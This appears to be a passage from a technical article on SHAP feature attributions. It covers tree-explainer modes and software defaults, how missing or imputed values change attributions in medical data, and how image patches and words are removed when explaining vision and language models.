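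For the 27% of inputs with an output of 1, the most important feature depends on which tree the algorithm built. If the tree splits on X₂ first, X₁ gets −0.49 and X₂ gets −0.25. If it splits on X₁ first, X₁ gets −0.29 and X₂ gets −0.45. The marginal attributions are about −0.40 for X₁ and −0.35 for X₂ with either tree.

Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 96 benchmark data sets and measured the importance of the effects of single features and of combinations of features. In 33 data sets, the path-dependent results differed by more than 30% from those calculated by applying the marginal rule to the full background data, so the choice of mode often changes the numbers a user sees. Because the comparison uses the marginal rule as the standard, it doesn't measure how far the path-dependent results were from the conditional expectation they were supposed to estimate.

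### Comparing the input with background rows

The interventional mode compares the input with each background row and averages the results, without using the training counts. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives the first complete proof that the algorithm works.

As implemented in shapiq, another Python package for Shapley-based explanations, the algorithm follows the input and one background row down the tree together. Whenever a split sends them to different branches, it follows both and records a condition for each. The input's branch applies only if the split feature is present, and the background row's branch applies only if it is absent. If the same feature separates them again further down, the earlier condition decides which branch to follow.

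Each leaf the algorithm reaches then belongs to exactly those coalitions that meet the conditions on its path. Suppose a leaf has value V, and its path requires e features to be known and r features to be absent. Its contribution to the attributions is

$$+V\,\frac{(e-1)!\,r!}{(e+r)!} \text{ for each known feature}, \qquad -V\,\frac{e!\,(r-1)!}{(e+r)!} \text{ for each absent feature}$$

The first fraction is the share of orders in which a given known feature comes last among the known features and before every absent one, so revealing it adds the leaf's value to v(S). The second fraction is the share of orders in which revealing a given absent feature removes that value.

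In Liu and colleagues' example, only X₁ separates the background row (0.7, 0) from the input. The input's leaf has value 10 and contributes +10 to X₁, while the background row's leaf has value −5 and contributes +5. X₁ therefore gets 15 against this row and 0 against each of the other three kinds of row. Rows like (0.7, 0) make up 10% of the data, so the average is the 1.5 in the table. Trees A and B give the same result because they have the same leaves, and the order of the splits no longer matters.

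The interventional mode has the disadvantages of the marginal rule, including off-data inputs, and is slow because it must go through the background rows. For a model with 20 trees of depth 5, Liu and colleagues explained 8,000 rows, using the same rows as background. The interventional mode took about 295 seconds and the path-dependent mode took 0.09 seconds. Their own algorithm, FastPD, sorts the background rows through the trees once and reuses the counts for every explanation. It did the same marginal calculation in 1.26 seconds, so for shallow trees like these, speed is now a weak reason to accept the path-dependent mode's dependence on tree structure. FastPD needs more time and memory as trees get deeper.

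SHAP may also use fewer background rows than the user supplies. Its documentation recommends 100 to 1,000, but Liu and colleagues report that the software uses at most 100. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, it logs a message when it reduces the sample, but Python does not display messages of this level by default. In the benchmark, results from 100 rows stayed within 30% of the full calculation on all but 9 data sets, and results from 50 rows did so on all but 18. Liu and colleagues suggest doubling the sample and checking whether the results change.

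### Which mode runs by default

In SHAP, the `TreeExplainer` class runs TreeSHAP, and its `feature_perturbation` setting selects the mode. With the default setting, "auto", the mode depends on whether the user supplies background data.

| | Path-dependent mode | Interventional mode |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by default | Without background data | With background data |
| Replaces absent features using | Training counts stored in the trees | Background rows |
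| Raw model output | Yes | Yes |
| Probabilities | No | Yes |
| Log loss, a measure of prediction error | No | Yes |

The "raw" output depends on the model. It is the log-odds for a two-class XGBoost model and a probability for a scikit-learn random forest. Explaining an XGBoost model's probabilities requires background data, and supplying it switches the explainer from the path-dependent mode to the marginal rule. The new chart may therefore differ from the earlier log-odds chart because the rule for absent features has changed as well as the scale.

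Published descriptions of the default are often incomplete. Gnasso writes that recent releases default to the marginal rule, which is true only when the user supplies background data. Older SHAP documentation is easy to misread this way because it lists "interventional" as the default before adding that the path-dependent mode is the default without data. A user could therefore request the interventional mode, forget the background data and get the path-dependent mode. Version 0.47.0, from March 2025, introduced "auto" as a more accurate name for the default, but an ordinary call still selects the same mode as before. According to the documentation, a future version will raise an error when a user requests the interventional mode without background data.

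Other updates can change a chart even when the model and script stay the same. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list three such fixes. Version 0.47.1 corrected wrong attributions for tree models built with newer scikit-learn versions, an error that affected data with missing values. Version 0.51.0 fixed invalid results from the path-dependent mode with small background data sets. Version 0.52.0 made missing values follow the XGBoost model's own branches when the calculation runs on a graphics processor. If a chart changes because of one of these fixes, the newer chart is more trustworthy.

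Upgrading SHAP can also make an old script select the wrong numbers. Before version 0.45.0, SHAP returned a list for models with several outputs, with one table of attributions per class. It now returns a single array whose first axis is the data rows. Selecting the second item used to return all attributions for the second class, but now returns the second row's attributions for every class.

Changing packages can also change the mode. shapiq has its own class called TreeExplainer, but it defaults to the path-dependent mode. SHAP automatically checks that the attributions add up to the model's output, but this check can't detect a change of mode because both modes satisfy local accuracy. In the two-tree example, the bars add up to 3 whether they are 4.25 and −1.25 or 1.5 and 1.5.

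## Absent features and values missing from the data

If a patient had a blood test, SHAP withholds the result in some steps of its calculation, and the test is an absent feature in those steps. The patient's record has a missing value in the column for that test if nobody did it.

A feature whose value is missing from the data can still belong to a coalition. Many models accept a blank as input, so when a test with no recorded result joins the coalition, the model receives the blank. The test's bar measures how the prediction changes when the blank replaces whatever stands in for the test when it is absent from the coalition. Despite its name, Lundberg and Lee's missingness property does not determine how large that bar should be.

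### What a blank can reveal

Doctors order tests for a reason, so a missing value can be informative about the patient. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* gives the example of a family doctor who sees no need to measure a patient's cholesterol, probably because the patient seems to be at low risk. The missing value then suggests a better outlook. The article also cites research on common laboratory tests in which the time of the request often predicted death within three years better than the result did.

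*Preserving Informative Presence* measures the effect in an early-warning model for hospital patients. With age and five vital signs, the model had an AUROC of 0.831. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. Adding a column for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised the AUROC to 0.849.

Tree models can use the fact that a value is missing directly, because many of them learn at each split which branch a missing value should follow. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) describes how missing values appear in SHAP plots of stroke data. Staff assessed paralysis in every patient, so most missing paralysis values were random, and their attributions fell in the middle of the plot. Missing glucose values came mostly from patients with low glucose,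 so their attributions can shift to one side.

### A hospital example

Half of a hospital's patients had a lab test. Half of the results were normal and half were raised. A model uses only the test result and predicts a risk of 20% if it is normal, 60% if it is raised and 10% if it is blank. The average predicted risk is therefore 40% for tested patients, 10% for untested patients and 25% overall.

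With one feature, the SHAP bar is the prediction minus the base value, and the base value depends on what replaces the absent test.

| Stand-in for the absent test | Base value | Normal result | Raised result | No test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank | 10 | +10 | +50 | 0 |
| Background data with blanks kept | 25 | −5 | +35 | −15 |
| Background data with blanks replaced by tested patients' results | 40 | −20 | +20 | −30 |

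An explainer that marks absent features as "missing" starts every chart at 10%, the risk of an untested patient. The average tested patient gets +30 points for having been tested. A normal result gets +10 points, even though it indicates a lower risk than the average tested patient's. The model has learned that a blank means a doctor saw no reason to test, so the explainer can't also use a blank to mean that it is unknown whether the patient was tested.

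Under the marginal rule with blanks kept, the chart starts at the overall average of 25%. The bar for a normal result is −5, the sum of two effects. Having been tested raises the expected risk from 25% to 40% (+15), and the normal result lowers it to 20% (−20). The bar for an untested patient is −15, which correctly describes how the model responds to the blank.

Replacing the blanks in the background data with results from tested patients removes untested patients from the comparison. The base value rises to 40%, and the bar for a tested patient reflects only the result. This suits a doctor who wants to know whether a result is good or bad, but the chart no longer starts at the average prediction for the hospital's patients.

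### Filling in the gaps before training

Many developers fill in (impute) missing values before they train the model, which changes both the model and the background data. Suppose a normal result is 4 and a raised one is 8, so the mean is 6. If the developer replaces every blank with 6, a tree model can learn that exactly 6 goes with a risk of 10%. The predictions and marginal attributions stay the same, but the −15 now appears beside a lab value of 6. A reader would conclude that a middling result lowers the risk, although the test was never done. Using the mean as a fixed baseline would also start the chart at 10% again, because 6 now means "untested".

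Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, built a dementia risk score from the records of about 500,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Which values are missing depends partly on how the study collected its data, so what a model learns from the gaps may not hold in a clinic. To prevent the model from using patterns in the missing values, Kavaklı and Tek replaced each one with a random draw from the recorded values in its column.

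In the hospital example, random draws would give half of the untested patients a 4 and the other half an 8. If the original predictions match the true risks, a retrained model predicts 15% for a value of 4 and 35% for a value of 8. The base value is still 25%, and the bars are −10 and +10 percentage points. The model can no longer distinguish tested from untested patients, but its predictions for tested patients are less accurate.

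Kavaklı and Tek measured this loss on an earlier dementia model. Its average precision, which is higher when the model ranks future cases near the top, was 0.127 when the model could use the gaps and 0.118 after they filled the gaps with random values. Part of the drop may come from the noise that random values add. The noise also affected their choice of features, which they based on SHAP values. They repeated the selection ten times with different random draws, got between 40 and 59 features each time, and kept the 38 that were selected at least eight times.

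### How imputation changes the charts

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, compared seven ways of handling missing values. They removed between 20% and 80% of the values at random from four data sets, then either filled them in with one of six methods or trained XGBoost directly on the incomplete data. After ten repetitions, they compared the Shapley values with those from the complete data. The table shows mean squared errors for California house prices with five of the seven approaches.

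| Approach | Prediction error, 20% missing | Shapley error, 20% missing | Prediction error, 80% missing | Shapley error, 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on data with gaps | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.346 |
| Column means | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.243 | 0.136 |
| DIMV, which assumes a normal distribution | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.260 | 0.073 |
| missForest, which uses random forests | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
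| GAIN, which uses neural networks | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.293 | 0.151 |

The approach with the best predictions did not have the most accurate Shapley values. With 20% of the data missing, missForest predicted best but DIMV had the lowest Shapley error. With 80% missing, XGBoost without imputation predicted best but had by far the highest Shapley error. On images of handwritten digits, however, missForest was best at both reconstructing the missing pixels and preserving the Shapley values, so the trade-off is not general.

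The plots also showed a change in which feature mattered most for house prices. Latitude was the most important with complete data, but median income came first under every approach when 20% of the values were missing. As the share of missing values rose to 80%, the importance of income fell from about 0.15 to 0.13 with imputation and rose from 0.33 to 0.69 with XGBoost.

Vo and colleagues conclude that using XGBoost directly, without imputation, can seriously affect explanations. The house-price charts are weak evidence because they compare XGBoost with a linear regression on the complete data, so both the type of model and the treatment of missing values change. The digit data, for which the paper names XGBoost as the prediction model, give a better comparison. With 20% missing, the Shapley error was 0.038 without imputation, 0.021 with mean imputation and 0.005 with missForest.

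Even there, the benchmark treats the attributions of a model trained on complete data as the truth. A model trained on data with gaps is a different model, and its attributions may describe it correctly even if they differ from those. The benchmark is useful for someone who wants to recover the attributions that complete data would have given, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model in use.

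The beeswarm plots, which draw one dot per row for each feature, show that with 40% of values missing, some blanks in the XGBoost model had attributions of about +1.6 for income and about −1.2 for latitude and longitude. The gaps were random, so a blank contained no information about the house. These large attributions reflect how the model's splits route blanks, not why a value was missing.

### The bar for a test nobody did

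Vo and colleagues also prove that in a linear model with one feature, a missing value filled in with the mean gets an attribution of zero, like any value that equals its reference. The feature's average absolute attribution therefore tends to shrink as more of its values are missing from the data being explained.

They add that gaps in the training data can increase the attributions of recorded values by changing the coefficient. In this one-feature case, however, filling in the mean gives the same coefficient as fitting the regression to the recorded rows alone. Random gaps make the coefficient less precise but do not bias it.

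With other models, the attribution for a filled-in value depends on the reference. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studied 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and complete records. A neural network predicted whether they would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly data sources: MRI scans, amyloid PET scans, spinal-fluid markers and a genetic test. The table shows the average share of the total absolute attribution that went to the hidden sources.

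| How the model handles a missing test | Mean values as reference | Background sample as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in the mean | 0% | 17.8% |
| Averages over 20 plausible values | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Fills in the mean and adds a "missing" flag | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Uses a learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Leaves the test out of the input | 19.0% | 13.1% |

The zero in the first row only means that the same values were used for tests missing from the data and for tests SHAP treated as absent. With a background sample and a nonlinear model, a feature can have a nonzero SHAP value even when it is set to its mean. All five approaches predicted about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

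Kamalov calls this credit "phantom attribution" and argues that a faithful explanation would give a missing test no credit. That is reasonable if the reader takes the bar as evidence from a scan. But some of the credit may correctly describe the model, because a placeholder can lead to a different prediction from the average prediction with other people's scans, and the bar shows that difference. In the hospital example, a zero for the untested patient would hide that the blank lowers the prediction by 15 points. The bar can stay in the chart with the label "not tested".

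### When whole sites lack a feature

Hospitals that pool their data often measure different variables, so one site may lack a whole block of columns. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* studies how important features are across a population when data are missing in this way. Here v(S) measures how accurately the model predicts real outcomes when only the features in S are known, and absent features follow the marginal rule.

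Imputation distorts this measure unevenly. Suppose a model predicts an outcome perfectly from one feature with a variance of 1. The mean squared error is 1 without the feature and 0 with it, so the feature's importance is 1. Now suppose half the rows lack the feature and someone fills in the mean. The filled-in mean doesn't help predict the outcome in those rows, so the error falls only to 0.5 and the importance appears to be 0.5. The filled-in values distort the error only in coalitions that contain the feature, and collecting more rows of the same kind will not correct this distortion.

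The paper's alternative, FUSHAP, starts with an estimate from a site that has every feature. It then works out how much each row there contributes to the estimate's error and learns to predict this contribution from the columns that the other sites have. It corrects the estimate by comparing the average predicted contribution at the complete site with the average at each other site. FUSHAP also tests whether each site's data are compatible and leaves out those that are not.

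In the simulations, one site had all ten features but only 300 rows. Three other sites had 2,000 rows each but lacked two of the features. The sites' populations also differed slightly. The table shows the results for a nonlinear model, the case where imputation did worst relative to FUSHAP.

| Method | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete site only | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.061 |
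| Complete site, reweighted to match the target population | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| All sites, gaps filled with means | 0.060 | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| FUSHAP | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| All sites, with the true values in the gaps | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Imputing the missing values first gave an error 3.1 times that of FUSHAP. Nearly all of the imputation error came from the filled-in values, since pooling the same rows with their true values gave an error of only 0.002. Reweighting the 300 complete rows, without using the other sites, reduced the error to 0.025, which accounts for most of FUSHAP's advantage over imputation.

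MICE, a more sophisticated imputation method, did no better than mean imputation. It predicts missing values from the other columns, but the simulated features were independent, so those columns held no information about the missing values. Better imputation might still help on correlated data, but the reported tests on real data cover only mean imputation.

Those tests used real records from which the researchers removed blocks of features. For a neural network that predicts cognitive test scores at Alzheimer's centres, imputation gave an error of 21.5, compared with 7.1 for the complete site alone and 1.8 for FUSHAP. Adding more than 11,000 patients with filled-in values tripled the error of using the complete site alone. On air-quality data from Beijing, imputation was much better than using one station alone, but still worse than FUSHAP. FUSHAP needs enough complete rows to learn its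 correction, and it did poorly in the simulations with only 100.

### Retraining without the feature

Another approach is to train a separate model for each coalition, using only that coalition's features, so that no stand-ins are needed. In the hospital example, a model trained without the lab column predicts 25% for everyone, which is the right base value for someone who doesn't know whether a patient had the test.

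Retrained models learn to predict the real outcome, while the separate regressions described earlier learn to predict the output of the model being explained. If that model has a fault that adds 20 points to the risk of everyone over 80, the regressions will reproduce the fault, but the retrained models will not. Retraining therefore shows what each feature adds to the best prediction one can learn from the data.

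Chen and colleagues note that retraining a model for each subset of features gives exact conditional expectations if every model is optimal. In practice, the retrained models are imperfect and unrelated to the original, so they are an unsatisfying explanation of it. With 61 features, this approach would also require training about 2.3 billion billion models.

### Training one model with random masking

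A single model can replace all of these if it is trained on incomplete inputs. At each training step, a special mark replaces a random set of features, and the model learns to predict the outcome from the rest. If the features are hidden at random, the mark carries no information of its own, and with a suitable training objective the model's output approaches the average outcome given the known features.

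SHAP can then use the mark for absent features and obtain conditional attributions without a second model. The attributions describe this model's own predictions, including any mistakes, and show how they change as it receives more features. But the method can't explain a model already trained in the usual way. Olsen, Glad and colleagues, in *Supplement to A Comparative Study of Methods*, left it out of their benchmark for this reason, adding that most models do not support missing features.

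*MaskSDM with Shapley values to improve flexibility, robustness, and explainability* (Zbinden, van Tiel and colleagues, 2025) applies random masking to the modelling of species distributions. Its model, MaskSDM, predicts which of 12,738 plant species grow at a location, using data from 95,104 vegetation plots. The model converts each of 61 variables, such as temperature or soil acidity, into a token, a list of numbers that a transformer network can process. Features from satellite images form one more token. During training, a learned mask token replaces a random selection of these tokens.

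The researchers compared MaskSDM with models retrained on particular sets of variables and with ordinary ways of filling in absent variables. The table shows the average AUROC across species as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

| Variables supplied | MaskSDM | Retrained model | Marginal draws | Mean | Values from similar plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 81.2 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
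| Longitude and latitude | 90.7 | 91.5 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 91.3 |
| 19 climate variables | 91.8 | 91.8 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 91.3 |
| All variables | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

MaskSDM, trained only once, predicted almost as well as the retrained models. Zbinden and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed the filling-in methods, but copying values from similar plots did slightly better when only longitude and latitude were available. Like the earlier benchmarks on real data, the table measures prediction from a few variables, so it supports using MaskSDM for conditional attributions but does not show that marginal attributions misdescribe an ordinary model.

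### When one mark has two meanings

MaskSDM uses the same mask token for withheld variables and unrecorded values. Adding an unrecorded value to a coalition therefore changes nothing, so its attribution at that location is always zero. The climate and soil variables have no gaps, so their mask tokens always stand for withheld values. But 83,010 of the 95,104 plots have no record of tree cover. Training masks half of the recorded values on average, so about 93% of the mask tokens for tree cover stand for unrecorded values. If surveyors tended to record tree cover in particular kinds of places, the token would carry information about the location.

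The hospital example shows the effect on the base value. Suppose training hides half of the tested patients' results behind the same blank that untested patients have. Of all patients, 50% are then untested, with a risk of 10%, and 25% are tested patients with a hidden result, with an average risk of 40%. The model learns to predict their combined average for a blank:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 40}{0.5 + 0.25} = 20$$

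This prediction is neither the 10% risk of an untested patient nor the 25% average risk of a patient we know nothing about. Hiding more results would bring it closer to 25%. If blanks are rare in training, the model's output for a blank may also be unreliable. This may be one reason TabPFN performed poorly when whole columns were blank.

Using two marks solves the problem in this example. The developer keeps "not tested" as an ordinary value of the lab column. For a random selection of patients, the developer replaces the column's value, whatever it is, with a separate "unknown" mark. Tested and untested patients are then equally likely to get the "unknown" mark, so the model learns to predict 25% for it. An untested patient gets −15 for "not tested", and a patient with a normal result gets −5.

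## Removing parts of images and text

A 224-by-224 photograph has more than 50,000 pixels, and changing one rarely affects how a model labels the picture. Explanations of image models therefore treat larger regions, such as patches or superpixels, as features. Patches are squares of equal size, and a grid of 16-by-16-pixel patches divides the photograph into 196. Superpixels are irregular regions of similar colour whose borders tend to follow the outlines of objects.

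In a table, a missing value can be replaced with one from another row, because a column means the same thing in every row. Positions in a photograph have no fixed meaning, since the top-left patch may show sky in one picture and fur in the next. Most image explainers therefore fill a hidden region with a colour, a blur or newly generated content. Text explainers insert a placeholder or leave the word out.

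### What each stand-in adds to a picture

| Stand-in | What fills the hidden region | Signal it adds or leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | One constant colour | Flat shapes with sharp edges |
| Mean colour | The average colour of the data set | Flat shapes, usually with less contrast |
| Random colours | Noise | A texture that photographs rarely have |
| Blur | A blurred copy of the region | The region's colours and coarse shapes |
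| Generated infill | Plausible content from a second model | Whatever the second model guesses |
| Leaving the patch out | Nothing | The shape and position of the gap |

Convolutional networks slide small filters across a picture, so they need a value at every pixel. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows how blacking out patches can mislead such a network. ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a flatworm, but with some patches blacked out, it labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Filling the patches with the mean colour or random colours caused similar problems.

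Blur did less harm, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph showed, so a blurred region isn't really absent. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, 2020) add that a blurred reference favours fine detail. A clear blue sky looks the same after blurring, so it gets almost no credit even if the model relies on it. They also tried replacing each pixel with the colour furthest from its own. This turns a black whale white but keeps its outline, so the replacement still contains much of the information it should remove.

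Generated infill comes closest to the conditional rule, because a generative model fills the hidden region with content that fits the visible surroundings. If an explainer hides a dog's head but not its body, a good generator produces another head, and the classifier still predicts "dog". The head then gets little credit, just as a column does when a correlated column is already known. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, warn that infill can introduce its own artefacts.

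Vision transformers can leave a patch out altogether. They turn each patch into a token that records its content and position, and each attention layer updates every token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weight of token j for token i comes from a score s:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

An explainer hides a patch by dropping its token or by setting its attention scores to a very large negative number before the softmax, which makes its attention weight zero. If four patches have equal scores, each has a weight of ¼, and hiding one raises the other three to ⅓. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax would leave the other three at ¼, so the weights would sum to ¾ instead of the 1 used in training.

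### A black reference in a dark picture

As in tables, SHAP gives no credit to a feature that equals its fixed baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues show the same effect with Integrated Gradients, which gave no credit to the black parts of a killer whale image when the baseline was black.

Suppose a picture has two patches, one black and one white, like a killer whale's markings. The model outputs 90 for this combination and 10 for any other.

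| Reference | v(∅) | v({black patch}) | v({white patch}) | v(both) | Attribution of black patch | Attribution of white patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| White | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Grey | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 40 |

The model's output depends equally on both patches, but only the grey reference gives them equal credit, because neither patch is grey. In a photograph of an elephant, the same reference would give too little credit to the animal's grey skin. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a black reference can give too little credit to the dark area that reveals a collapsed lung.

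### Measuring missingness bias

Jain and colleagues introduced the term missingness bias for errors that come from the stand-in and not from the loss of information. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_c p'_c \,\ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

Here p_c is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p′_c is the share after random masking. The result is zero if the shares stay the same. If a model labels half of all clean scans "tumour" but only 10% of the masked ones, it is

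$$0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

The formula can miss bias because opposite errors cancel. If 20 tumour scans switch to "healthy" and 20 healthy scans switch to "tumour", the share of scans with each label doesn't change.

The measure can also indicate bias where there is none. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and the mask covers everything. The best guess for every scan is then "healthy", so the share predicted healthy rises from 60% to 100% and the formula gives ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, even though this is how a model should behave without any information. A shift is therefore good evidence of missingness bias only if the visible regions are enough to identify the class.

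### Black patches against dropped tokens

Sridhar and colleagues credit Jain and colleagues with this formula, but Jain and colleagues used other measures in their 2022 experiments. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and dropped tokens for ViT-S, then measured how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes, how often a label changed and how close in meaning the new label was to the old one.

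With patches removed, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its labels changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image removed, the new labels had little to do with what the image showed. ViT-S kept most of its labels, and when a label changed, the new one was usually related to the old.

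This comparison changes both the network and the way patches are removed. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S too, the model still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when they dropped the tokens. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the transformer itself.

The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, a method related to SHAP that hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the most important patches under two different colours agreed barely more often than randomly chosen patches. For ViT-S, the explanations agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens involves no colour, so the agreement is not evidence that the explanations were right.

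Training on images with half the patches removed largely fixed the problem in ResNet-50 but made little difference to ViT-S. Jain and colleagues conclude that vision transformers don't need such training. That would be an advantage, because a retrained network is no longer the model someone wanted to explain.

### How much of a picture SHAP hides

SHAP hides more of the image than this conclusion covers. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so with 196 patches, about three-quarters of the weight falls on coalitions that lack more than a quarter of the image.

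Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, tested seven ways of removing patches from the images given to a larger transformer, ViT-Base. They used everyday photographs, pictures of pets and X-rays of bones and joints. Most of the methods worked well with less than 25% of the patches missing. As more patches were removed, the predictions of models without extra training moved further from the original ones, even with attention masking.

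The two papers disagree partly because Jain and colleagues counted changed labels, while Covert and colleagues compared probabilities. Comparing probabilities is more relevant to SHAP. If hiding patches lowers the probability of "dog" from 95% to 55%, the label stays the same, but SHAP still has a drop of 40 percentage points to distribute.

Covert and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune a copy g of the model f on randomly masked pictures, so that its output stays as close as possible to the original model's output on the full picture:

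$$\min_g \; E\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The copy approximates the conditional rule, as the surrogate regressions do for tables. After this training, setting patches to zero worked about as well as masking the attention. Training the copy to handle missing patches mattered more than how the patches were removed, much as with random masking on tabular data.

Covert and colleagues then trained another transformer, called ViT Shapley, to output all 196 attributions in one pass. Its estimates were about as accurate as those of Kernel SHAP after 120,000 model runs per picture. In a deletion test on X-rays, removing patches in ViT Shapley's order lowered the average probability of the correct class to 0.31, compared with 0.54 for the best rival method and 0.85 for a random order. The comparison favours ViT Shapley because the test used the fine-tuned copy, the same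 model ViT Shapley was trained to explain.

ViT Shapley also did best with a separately trained evaluation model. But several other methods beat it when Covert and colleagues retrained a classifier on pictures with the important patches removed. They suspect that the retrained classifier recognised objects by the shape of the hole, which would mean that a patch can still provide information when the model ignores it. When they withheld the patches' positions from the classifier, ViT Shapley was ahead again for small numbers of removed patches.

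### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumour". The label stays the same when only part of the relevant region is visible. When they black out irrelevant regions, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Predictions for masked scans generally shifted towards "healthy", even when the central patches, where tumours are most likely, stayed visible.

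Their method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its raw class scores z with a linear formula:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

For the four classes of the brain-scan data, W and b contain only 20 numbers. MCal fits them on pairs of clean and masked inputs, so that the corrected scores for the masked input predict the class that the original model chose for the clean one. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each fraction of hidden features, because the bias grows as more features are hidden.

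They tested MCal on three kinds of medical data:

- **Images:** black patches on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope pictures of breast tissue.
- **Text:** the string "UNKWORDS" in place of words in two sets of medical exam questions.
- **Tables:** column means in three data sets, with XGBoost models.

MCal often left less missingness bias than retraining the whole model did. Retraining worked better on the brain scans, where it reduced the bias to 0.0007. It did poorly on the exam questions, where it left biases of 0.17 and 0.15, and it left about 0.006 on each of the tables. Much of MCal's success came from using a separate correction for each fraction, since a single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining. On two of the tables, XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values increased the bias.

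The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues kept only the patches that SHAP or LIME ranked highest and found that the model lost less confidence after the correction. But MCal trains the model to keep its original label on masked inputs, so confidence should drop less even if the ranking is poor.

### Whether a corrected model is still the original

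Sridhar and colleagues write that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they intend the corrected version to replace the original in use. When it does, an explanation of the corrected version describes the model that makes the decisions. If a hospital keeps the original model for its decisions and uses MCal only for its charts, the charts are harder to justify because they explain a different model.

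Suppose the original model gives a complete scan a score of 2 in favour of "tumour", and black patches lower every score by 3. MCal learns to add 3. If it also adds 3 to the complete scan, the chart ends at 5, although the doctor saw a score of 2.

A separate correction for complete inputs doesn't guarantee a match either. MCal fits the model's predicted class and ignores the predicted probability, so on complete inputs a more confident score always fits better. The simplest solution is to leave complete inputs uncorrected, so that the bars add up to the original prediction minus the corrected base value.

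Even so, such a chart estimates what the original model would have predicted if the hidden regions were merely unknown, as regression methods for the conditional rule do. It no longer describes how that model reacts to black patches. The estimate is usually more useful, but MCal works from only a few scores. If the black patches lead the network to give the same scores to a scan with a visible tumour and a healthy scan, no correction of those scores can distinguish the two scans.

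### Removing a word from a sentence

Jain and colleagues write that removing words from a sentence is easy, unlike removing objects from a picture. But the shortened sentence may mean something else. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the exam question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", with chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles as the options. The table shows what happens when an explainer removes "NOT".

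| Method | What the model receives | Signal it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Which one of these animals does lay eggs | A fluent question with the opposite meaning |
| Mask token | Which one of these animals does ___ lay eggs | A gap, if the model has learned what the token means |
| Placeholder string | Which one of these animals does UNKWORDS lay eggs | A strange word that the model may try to interpret |
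| Attention masking | "does" as word 6 and "lay" as word 8, with word 7 ignored | A jump in the word positions |

Suppose the model gives "dogs" a probability of 90% for the original question and 10% for the opposite question, produced by deleting "NOT". If "NOT" is the only feature and deletion is the absence rule, its attribution is +80 points. Someone who couldn't read the word, and thought it equally likely to be a negation or not, would expect the model to give 50%, which makes the attribution +40. The +80 figure correctly measures the difference between the two questions, but it overstates how much the prediction changes when an unknown word is revealed.

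Deleting words can also produce nonsense. Qin and colleagues give the example "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Deleting "green" leaves "He is a hand". They prefer to replace the word with a mask token, which they think removes its meaning without adding artefacts. This is plausible for models such as BERT, which are trained to predict masked words. But most chat models are trained to predict the next word, so a mask token may be as unfamiliar to them as a black square is to ResNet-50.

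*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with mask tokens. In it, an invented reward model, which rates the quality of a text, scores "I like apples" at 2.1.

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
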